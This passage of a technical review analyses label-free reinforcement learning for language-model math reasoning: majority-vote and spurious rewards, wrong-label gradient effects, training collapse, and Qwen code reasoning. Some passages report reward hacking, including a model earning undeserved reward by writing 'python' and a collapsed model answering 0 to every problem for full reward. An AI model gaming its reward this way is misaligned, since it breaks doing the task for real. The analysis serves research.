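Lin and colleagues combined the three models' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 and found that 44.5% of the problems stayed right, 21.6% degraded (not counting the marginal group) and 0.7% were learned, or about 31 degraded for each one learned. They conclude that training mostly sharpens answers the model already had.

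These counts are hard to reconcile with the scores in the same paper. Leaving out marginal cases, the Llama model's accuracy on the degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points. These problems make up 53.8% of the benchmark, so they alone should have lowered its overall accuracy by about 34 points. Yet Lin and colleagues report that its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They say that gains on problems the model could already solve mask these losses, but only 14 problems stayed right in this run, and the model's average accuracy on them fell slightly.

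The two sets of figures may describe different points in training. The first three checkpoints may already include most of the early gain, and the reported pass@1 may come from the best checkpoint rather than the last. In that case, the model improved and then collapsed, as in other long runs. Lin and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on MATH-500. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the same model rose from the same 43.9% to 61.6% after ten epochs.

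If so, the number of learned problems is probably too low, because it leaves out any problem the model learned before the first checkpoints. Qwen3-4B rose from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500 but was counted as learning only two problems. The 372 problems that stayed right each had at least 70% correct responses when tracking began, so they alone imply an accuracy of at least 52% on the whole set. That is nearly all of the untrained model's score, so the model had probably improved before tracking began. The counts are therefore better evidence of late damage than of how little the model learned.

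### How correct answers disappear

To see when the damage happens, Lin and colleagues measured the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In most runs, the flip rate rose early while different answers competed for the majority, then fell as the model settled on one answer per problem. Accuracy started to differ between models only after the flip rate had fallen.

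The early period of training has been called the Correct-Answer Extinction Window, because a correct answer can still win votes then but rarely recovers afterwards. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none in the last third of training. The share of sampled responses that were correct dropped from 41.1% while the flip rate was high to 3.3% after it fell.

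Lin and colleagues describe the process in three phases. At first, either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one can win the majority vote. Then, each time the wrong answer wins, training makes the correct one less common, so the wrong answer is more likely to win the next vote. Once more than half the responses give the wrong answer, the label stops changing and the correct answer almost disappears. The period before the label stopped changing lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME.

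This matches the theory for a problem on which two answers start out about equally common, but it doesn't explain most of the degraded problems. Outside the marginal group, these all started with at least half their responses correct, and their initial accuracy must have averaged at least 63% to fall by 63 points. In a vote among 64 responses, an answer with a 63% share wins nearly every time. So the labels on these problems should have been correct at first and made the correct answer more common.

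Something other than these problems' own labels must have started the decline, most likely updates from other problems. When tracking began, the Llama model almost never solved 182 of the 500 problems, and any wrong majority answers on them would have changed parameters that all the problems share. Lin and colleagues also suggest that training on hard problems erodes performance on easier ones. This would help explain why removing wrong labels stabilised Wang and colleagues' models.

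Lin and colleagues tested a method that tries to protect correct answers during the window, without using an answer key. It makes three changes to the training:

1. It lowers the rewards for a problem while its majority answer keeps changing.
2. It gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. It skips most updates on problems where several answers competed before one took over.

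In the example with eight responses, the second rule would give a small reward to the two responses ending in 15 but not to the one ending in 9. It would do this even if 15 were wrong, so it can also help wrong answers persist.

On MATH-500, the method reduced the Llama model's degraded problems from 301 to 140 and raised the number that stayed right from 14 to 160. Pass@1 was 57.3% with the method and 52.1% without it. The number of learned problems rose only from one to four, so the method mainly prevented losses. It also improved average accuracy across four benchmarks by 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B.

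Ordinary majority-vote training hurt the Llama model more on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME benchmarks, because the model could solve many MATH-500 problems but gave wrong majority answers to many others. On AIME 2025, the model scored zero before and after training, so its score could not fall. On AIME 2024, it got worse on only two of the 30 problems and was always wrong on 23. Lin and colleagues accordingly say their method works best where initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%.

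### Gains from training on wrong answers

Training on one problem can also help the model solve others, even when the training rewards wrong answers. He et al. chose six MATH-500 problems on which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem for 100 epochs, using the average log-probability of a response's tokens as the reward. They tested each copy on two other problems that the untrained model got wrong. As the model became more confident in its wrong answers to the training problem, its answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

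The two test problems weren't a random sample, since both had changed from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained on them directly. The model's most confident responses to them were therefore usually correct already. Training on a different problem apparently made the model favour its confident responses in general, which helped on these two. The same change could do harm on a problem where the most confident response is wrong. With only two test problems, the experiment can't show how often such corrections happen, and because it used a confidence reward, it can't show whether majority voting produces them.

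He and colleagues report a similar result for majority voting on small training sets. Training didn't collapse, and it improved the model's reasoning even when its initial majority answers were wrong. Shao and colleagues' test of incorrect rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a larger example, but that model also improved with random rewards, so much of its gain may have had little to do with the labels.

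The share of wrong labels can't by itself determine whether training fails. Some models improved when all or nearly all their labels were wrong, but others collapsed on DAPO-17k, where many of the labels were right. The size of the training set, the length of training, and the effect of each wrong label on the model's answers to other problems also matter.

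## Gradient measurements: why wrong labels can cancel out

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems of MATH-500, the accuracy of its majority answer among 64 responses rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening alone could not have caused this rise, because the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 problems. Wilson and colleagues start from this puzzle in their October 2026 preprint and argue that every update combines many problems, so a wrong label does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model's parameters in the same direction.

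### Comparing updates on the same responses

For each response, there is a direction in which to change the parameters that makes the response more probable. This direction is the gradient of the response's log-probability. GRPO multiplies each gradient by the response's advantage and adds up the results over all responses *j* to all problems *i*:

$$G(r) = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

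Only the advantages depend on the reward, so Wilson and colleagues stored each response's gradient once and used these gradients to compute the update that any reward would have produced. Because a full gradient has billions of entries, they compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a method that roughly preserves the angles between them.

They compare updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In their tests, compression changed these cosines by at most 0.004.

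A problem's own gradient had little effect on the model's output for that problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an equal step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the output on that problem.

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong but at least one response was correct. According to a first-order estimate, the combined majority-vote update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of these problems.

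The 1.7 to 1.9 figure comes from only eight problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for a much larger share of the change in small batches. With 16 problems per batch, that share was 3.4% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 25.7% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This fits He and colleagues' finding that models collapse sooner when each update uses only one problem, since a wrong label then determines the whole update.

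### Agreement with the gold update

Two updates can differ simply because they come from different problems. To allow for this, Wilson and colleagues split each set of problems into two halves and measured three cosines across them: *X* between the majority-vote update and the gold update, *Y* between two gold updates, and *Z* between two majority-vote updates. Random variation between problems lowers all three, and the following ratio corrects for it:

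$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

It estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates would be in an unlimited batch. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *X* is 0.399, *Y* is 0.438 and *Z* is 0.362, so the ratio is about 1.00. (The reported value is 1.013. An estimate can exceed 1 even though a cosine can't.)

| Model | Problems | Gold against gold (*Y*) | Majority vote against gold (*X*) | $c_\infty$ (95% interval) |
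|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five untrained models, the corrected cosine is 1 within the margin of error. The estimates are less precise for the Llama models, whose intervals reach down to 0.92 and 0.94. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the intervals are narrow, other rewards have cosines between 0.96 and 0.98 with the gold direction, which is short of 1. The Llama intervals are too wide to detect a shortfall that small.

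### The misdirection formula

The majority-vote update has one part that lies along the gold update and another at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

Wilson and colleagues call β the *shrinkage*. It is the fraction of the gold update that the majority vote fails to deliver, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The sideways part is *misdirection*, and its size relative to the gold update is $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$. Together they determine the cosine:

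$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}$$

Misdirection depends on how the errors from different problems add up. If 100 arrows of equal length point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about ten times as long as one arrow, but if they all point the same way, it is 100 times as long. Applying this to a batch of *B* problems gives

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

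Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label, and $s_g$ is the typical size of one problem's gold gradient. The coherences, $\rho_e$ for errors and $\rho_g$ for gold gradients, measure how closely the contributions of two different problems align in direction, on average. A coherence of 0 means the contributions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

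Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the gold gradients, the gold coherence is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. With 256 problems, the denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors are incoherent, $R_\perp^2$ is 0.6/6.1, or about 0.098, and the cosine is about 0.95. If they are as coherent as the gold gradients, $R_\perp^2$ is about 0.40 and the cosine is about 0.85. The table gives results for other batch sizes.

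| Problems per batch | Cosine, incoherent errors | Cosine, errors as coherent as gold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.86 |

A larger batch removes incoherent errors however many labels are wrong, but it hardly reduces coherent ones, so the share of wrong labels still matters if the errors are coherent. In an unlimited batch, the cosine for coherent errors would be 0.86 with 60% wrong labels and 0.98 with 20%.

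### What wrong labels have in common with correct ones

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gold gradients of two problems was 0.022 when both had correct majorities and 0.0066 when both had wrong majorities. The errors caused by the wrong labels had an average cosine of only 0.0002 between problems, less than the 0.0007 from a random reward on the same responses. Consistent with this, the total error in a batch grew roughly with the square root of the number of problems, while the total gold signal grew at an increasing rate.

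These measurements also suggest how training on a wrong label can help. On the problems with wrong majorities, the majority-vote gradients had an average cosine of 0.0093 with one another, so they shared a direction. But their differences from the gold gradients had no direction in common, so most of the shared direction must also be present in the gold gradients.

In the earlier example, five responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. If 15 is correct, the gold reward and the majority vote assign opposite rewards to the responses ending in 12 and 15, but both make the response ending in 9 less likely. Both would do the same to a response that ran out of space before giving an answer. About a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had no readable answer at the start, so learning to finish with one is probably part of the shared direction, although Wilson and colleagues don't identify what that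 direction consists of.

This could help explain why He and colleagues saw gains on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. With so few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, the useful part of the update must have come from problems with wrong labels.

### Changing the structure of the errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the number of errors from their structure. They flipped the same share of rewards either at random or by a rule that, on every problem, took rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones.

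They also tested other rewards on the same responses. A "random vote" takes its label from one randomly chosen response. A "self-certainty vote" takes the answer whose responses have the highest combined self-certainty. The reward model is a separate network trained to score responses.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Error coherence (× 1,000) | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.01 |
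| Random flips, 30% | 30.8% | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| Flips by length, 10% | 9.7% | 48.3 | 0.77 |
| Flips by length, 20% | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.29 |
| Flips by length, 30% | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty vote | 23.3% | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| Random vote | 18.9% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.98 |
| Response length | – | 14.2 | −0.42 |

Random flips leave the direction of the expected update unchanged because they weaken the reward for correct responses equally on every problem. If each reward flips with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update, so 20% random flips make it 40% smaller. If the same number of flips are chosen by response length instead, the update turns far away from the gold direction, because every problem then pushes the model towards short responses.

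Coherence alone doesn't rank the rewards in the table, though. The reward model's errors are more coherent than the errors from flipping 20% of rewards by length, but its update stays much closer to gold. The size of the shared error matters too, and so does its direction. A shared error along the gold update only changes the length of the step, while a large one against it can reverse the step, which is how the cosine becomes negative. (For graded scores such as the reward model's, part of the measured error may simply reflect a different scale from gold.)

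Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and also concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model could earn undeserved rewards by using the word "python", and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips.

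But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in that second study when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. In theory, this should only have slowed its learning. Evidently, some models can become unstable even when their updates point in the right direction on average.

A third study in the review comes closest to testing wrong majority labels, because it replaced correct answers with the model's own wrong ones. This lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training didn't collapse, but accuracy fell with each increase in the share of wrong labels. Weaker updates could explain part of that loss, even if the errors don't all push the model in the same direction.

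### Differences between Qwen and Llama

The gradient measurements don't suggest that wrong majority labels mislead Llama models more than Qwen models, but they do show a weaker gold signal in Llama. The gold updates from two halves of the problems had a cosine similarity of 0.37 and 0.44 on the two Llama models, and 0.61 to 0.84 on the Qwen models. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the part of the gold signal shared across problems outweighs the part specific to each problem beyond about 40 problems for the Qwen3 models and 66 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With the same batch size, a Llama model would therefore learn from noisier updates under either reward.

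This fits training results that Wilson and colleagues compiled from other groups. The first two rows below come from Zhao and colleagues, who averaged scores on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The others are approximate MATH-500 scores from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). All six models trained on problems separate from the test set.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Gold reward | Share of gold gain |
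|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 78.5 | 78 | about 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 52 | 71 | 86.5 | 55% |

The Llama models gained little from either majority voting or correct answers. Wrong labels can account for only one or two points of the difference. The largest shortfall was in a Qwen model, which trained on the harder DAPO problems. But both Llama models are instruct models and all three Qwen models are base models, so model family may not be the cause.

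Self-certainty seems to depend more on the model. It can favour responses of a certain length, so Wilson and colleagues measured its alignment with gold with and without controlling for length.

| Model | $c_\infty$, self-certainty as used | $c_\infty$, controlled for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.79 |
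| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.76 |

With length controlled, alignment is 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 for the Llama instruct models. But models train on the uncontrolled reward, and Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest alignment on that measure. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 59.5% to 81.2%, slightly above the 79.0% it reached with the gold reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from the gold reward, and self-certainty gave it 90% of that gain. Alignment before training is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will improve.

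### Twenty-six steps of training

To see whether errors stay incoherent as the model changes, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with majority-vote rewards and, separately, with gold rewards, using the same problems in the same order. Only about a third of the training problems had a correct majority, yet the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates on the same batch was 0.93 at the start. It fell to 0.81 at step 10 and was 0.97 at step 20. A second run showed a similar drop in the agreement between gold updates, which the researchers can't explain.

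Training on majority votes also corrected some answers on problems outside the training set. On the 134 level 5 problems in MATH-500, its hardest, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66. By step 20, 13 of those answers had become right, while three of the 68 correct ones had become wrong. Resampling the trained model changed about 7% of wrong majority answers to right ones by chance, compared with the observed 20%. That baseline is rough because it uses votes of 32 responses instead of 64, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13 corrections.

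Most of the improvement still looks like sharpening. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of single responses rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 with gold labels, so majority-vote labels produced about 90% of the gain from gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with gold labels, so here majority-vote labels produced about a quarter of the gain. The sharpening theory predicts the rise in single-response accuracy but not the small rise in majority accuracy with majority-vote labels.

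Using 512 problems per step instead of 256 did not clearly close the gap with gold on the level 5 problems. Wilson and colleagues conclude that noise within individual updates can't be the main reason for the gap. Errors may instead accumulate from step to step.

Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk would. If the similarity stayed at 0.03, the shared part of the error would exceed the rest after about 33 steps, by the same arithmetic as for batches. This estimate is extrapolated from nine steps, but 33 steps is beyond the end of these runs and well within the length of the runs that collapsed elsewhere.

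The timing of the labels mattered more than their accuracy. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These offline labels were right on 33% of the problems, and the online labels on 35%. The online labels produced 98% of the gold update's component, but the offline labels produced only 63%. Misdirection was slightly higher with offline labels (0.29) than with online labels (0.24). Offline labels mainly made the update smaller, so they may slow training more than they misdirect it.

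### Problems with no correct response

The main comparison excludes problems whose responses all get the same gold reward, because these problems add nothing to the gold update. This removed 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. All 16 responses to each of these problems must have been wrong, because the comparison kept all 88 problems in the batch that had a correct majority. The majority vote still produces an update for most such problems, always in favour of a wrong answer.

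When Wilson and colleagues put the 92 problems back, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 and the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. The corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985, so the added errors also seem to average out in large batches. The cosine for this batch, calculated from these figures, fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, and the part of the update along the gold direction grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the length of the gold update. Even problems with no correct responses apparently pushed the model partly in a useful direction, perhaps again by rewarding finished answers.

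The measurements don't cover much harder problem sets, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose only 26 of 256 problems have any correct response, the gold coherence is still 0.02, and the other 230 problems each add an unrelated error as large as one gold gradient. Together, the errors would be about 2.4 times as long as the gold update, and the cosine would be about 0.38. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take a batch about 70 times larger. If no problem had a correct response, there would be no gold update to outweigh the errors, however large the batch.

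If this inference is right, wrong labels should matter more on very hard sets even when their errors are incoherent. The AIME sets are also small, with 30 problems each, which adds to the difficulty. Wilson and colleagues estimated, for three models, the batch size at which the shared gold signal outweighs the rest, and a batch of 30 is below all three estimates. Gains on AIME probably depend more on how many majority answers are right from the start.

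### Why removing wrong labels can still prevent collapse

Wang and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they removed the wrong labels, which seems to contradict the idea that such labels cancel out. But their runs lasted two epochs, while the gradient comparison stops at step 20, and errors that are harmless in one update can build up over hundreds. Removing wrong labels also removes every problem without a correct response, and the main gradient comparison excludes those problems.

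The two groups also measure harm differently. Wang and colleagues prove that a larger Corrective Advantage Gap on a problem lowers the upper limit on how closely its majority-vote and gold gradients can agree. Their result covers each problem separately, so it can't show whether the disagreements cancel across a batch. But the misdirection formula also depends on the size of each error, so correcting the labels with the largest gaps could help under either account.

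Collapse looks like a case of coherent errors. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams in one and a formula in the other, but then gave 0 as its final answer to both. Because all its responses gave 0 as the final answer, they all earned the full reward.

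At the start of training, the wrong majority answer differs from problem to problem, so the errors that wrong labels cause in the gradient also differ and can cancel out. Once 0 becomes a common answer to many problems, the wrong labels on those problems all reward answering 0, and their errors no longer cancel. This would explain how errors could cancel early in training and the model still collapse later, but the measurements of Wilson and colleagues end too soon to test it. They report that the entropy of their majority-vote run rose sharply after step 15, but they did not analyse that stage.

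Lin and colleagues found that, during repeated training on a benchmark, a model got worse at problems it could already solve. This would also be consistent with errors that share a direction. Wilson and colleagues expect this when a model trains on the same problems many times, and they recommend fresh and varied ones.

The results of He and colleagues on training-set size suggest the opposite, since their model collapsed on large sets but not on small ones that it saw many times. Perhaps the model's answers on the small sets became unanimous, which ended the updates before the errors could spread to other problems. Measuring error coherence throughout both kinds of run would show whether it rises only on the large sets, and whether it does so before accuracy falls.

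## What pretraining gave the Qwen models

Since wrong labels don't seem to mislead Llama models more than Qwen models, the larger gains on Qwen probably depend on what those models could already do. If a model can already use a good method for solving problems but doesn't always do so, even a weak reward may make it use that method more often. Some researchers have looked for such methods in Qwen models, and others have tried to teach them to Llama models.

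### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues compared how their models wrote solutions before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run code. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then wrote what the program would print (10.816653826391969, correct to 14 decimal places), and gave the right answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*.

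| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT (fine-tuned) | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(One of their tables gives 35.0% instead of 28.0% for the first model, but only 28.0% fits that model's overall score of 49.4%.) The Llama models, the OLMo-2-7B base model and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote no code.

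Code reasoning is therefore useful in the Qwen2.5-Math models, but not in the whole Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B's responses with code did worse than those without it. The OLMo comparison is weak, because only ten OLMo responses had no code.

Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included many worked solutions with code. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, but stopped using code when they rewrote the problems with a different story. Lambert suggests in Interconnects that the model's developers may have used synthetic solutions produced with mathematical tools, but adds that nobody can be sure without the training data.

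### How training changes the style

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, every reward except the random one raised code use to around 90% within 15 steps. The random reward raised it more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. After that, the rewards had different effects. The table shows the model at step 150.

| Reward | Responses with code | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65% | 49.4% |
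| Gold | 47% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 76.4% |
| Incorrect | 86% | 73.6% |
| Format | 93% | 71.4% |
| Random | 82% | 65.0% |

The gold reward produced the highest accuracy with the least code. Code use fell again under this reward as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The 72% under majority voting suggests that the same happened there to a smaller extent, so majority voting did more for this model than make it write Python.

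Shao and colleagues sorted the problems by whether the model used code before and after training, to see where the gains came from. Each model moved towards the style, code or language, that already worked better for it. Problems on which the model switched from language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over the rewards, and 78.7% for the 1.5B model. For Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of the gain came from problems on which it stopped using code.

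A calculation shows why a weak reward could be enough for this. Suppose 65% of the responses to a problem use code, and these earn the reward 60.9% of the time, while the others earn it 28.0% of the time. The average reward is 0.49, so responses with code have an average advantage of +0.12 and the others −0.21. If the same thing happens on most problems, the push towards code adds up over the batch, even though the problems have different answers. A majority vote would have this effect whenever responses with code agree with the majority more often than the others do, and a few wrong labels would hardly change it.

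Wilson and colleagues found a shared direction in updates from different problems, and a change of style may be part of it. But the real advantage of code within a single problem may be smaller than calculated here, since the model may use code mostly on problems where it works well.

### Forcing and forbidding code

Shao and colleagues tested whether code causes higher accuracy by making each model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python." This opening raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score without training.

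| Model | Usual MATH-500 accuracy | With the Python sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The Python sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points, over half the gain from majority-vote training, but greatly reduced the Llama models' accuracy. It does more than switch a model to code. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 22%, although the model already used code in 92% of its responses. Even if all its other responses had become wrong, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 37%. Meaningless Latin placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 68.8%, more than the Python sentence did, so part of the gain may come from any change that stops the model from responding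 in its usual way.

They also trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its responses after 20 steps. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the sentence, while the other models gained little.

In the opposite test, a response earned the format, incorrect or gold reward only if it did not contain the word "python". The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that its whole effect had come from code. The gold reward still worked. The incorrect reward raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, though its gains on AMC and AIME shrank, so spurious rewards must bring out other habits besides code reasoning.

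Repetition may be another. Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, and a reward for responses without obvious repetition improved both Qwen2.5-Math models but not the others.

The format and incorrect rewards lowered OLMo-2-7B-SFT's accuracy on their own, but raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when combined with the ban on code. A spurious reward can evidently help a model outside the Qwen family if it discourages a behavior that lowers that model's accuracy.

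### How clipping could favour common behaviour

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which could favour common behaviour in the following way:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 64 problems. GRPO uses these 1,024 responses for eight updates in a row, with 128 responses in each.
2. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio *R* of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it.
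3. If *R* is above 1.2, GRPO ignores further pushes upwards but still applies pushes downwards. If *R* is below 0.8, it ignores pushes downwards but still applies pushes upwards.
4. With random rewards, pushes in the two directions are equally strong on average, so they cancel while *R* is between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, only the pushes back towards it remain.

The average update for a token is therefore proportional to

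$$\begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le R \le 1.2 \\ -\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\nabla_\theta R$ is the change in the parameters that makes the token more probable.

A chance rise can easily take a rare token past the upper limit and trigger the downward push. A very common token, like the one at 0.85 in the earlier example, can never reach that limit, so only the upward push can act on it. Over many steps, probability should shift from rare tokens to common ones. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, common behaviour includes writing Python, which happens to help.

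Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the formula, put all 1,024 responses into one update, or drew only as many responses as one update needs. The last two methods make only one update per set of responses, so *R* stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. Without clipping, token probability and code use no longer rose steadily, and accuracy no longer improved on average.

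Each of these comparisons has a flaw. The two versions with a single update per set of responses made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less chance to change. Removing clipping kept the number of updates the same but made the results vary greatly between runs.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability that the random reward was 1. Even at 0.001, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually gained 15 to 20 points. At that rate, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains any reward, and the others produce no update.

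### A conflicting set of runs

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found nearly the reverse. Accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. They report matching the earlier settings except for the prompt, which told the model to put its answer in a box. They believe that Shao and colleagues left this instruction out, but it appears in the default Qwen prompt that Shao's team lists. The cause of the disagreement is unclear. Chance may account for some of it, since results without clipping vary so much.

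Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. They calculate that the ordinary part of a response's contribution to the update is on average at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

This comparison doesn't settle the matter because it considers only size and ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary contributions point randomly up or down, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of responses. If the effect of clipping always pointed the same way, its total would catch up after about 300 responses, fewer than the 1,024 used in each step of the earlier experiment. The calculation doesn't show whether it does point the same way. The conflicting runs are a stronger objection than this comparison.

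Their entropy measurements are more relevant to label-free training. Under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve in both cases. When they trained the model on harder problems from past AIME contests, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs without improving much, even with clipping. They conclude that lower entropy helps only if a model already puts most of its probability on correct solutions. Rewards for confidence are designed to lower entropy, so the same condition should apply to them.

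### Can stronger models learn from random rewards?

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gains, a *reward-misalignment model*. Suppose *n* of the *G* responses to a problem are correct. Before normalisation, the gold reward gives the correct responses a total advantage of *n*(1 − *n*/*G*). A random reward gives them zero on average, so they lose

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{loss}) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

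With 16 responses, the average loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards harm stronger models less, so these models should train more steadily and be more likely to improve.

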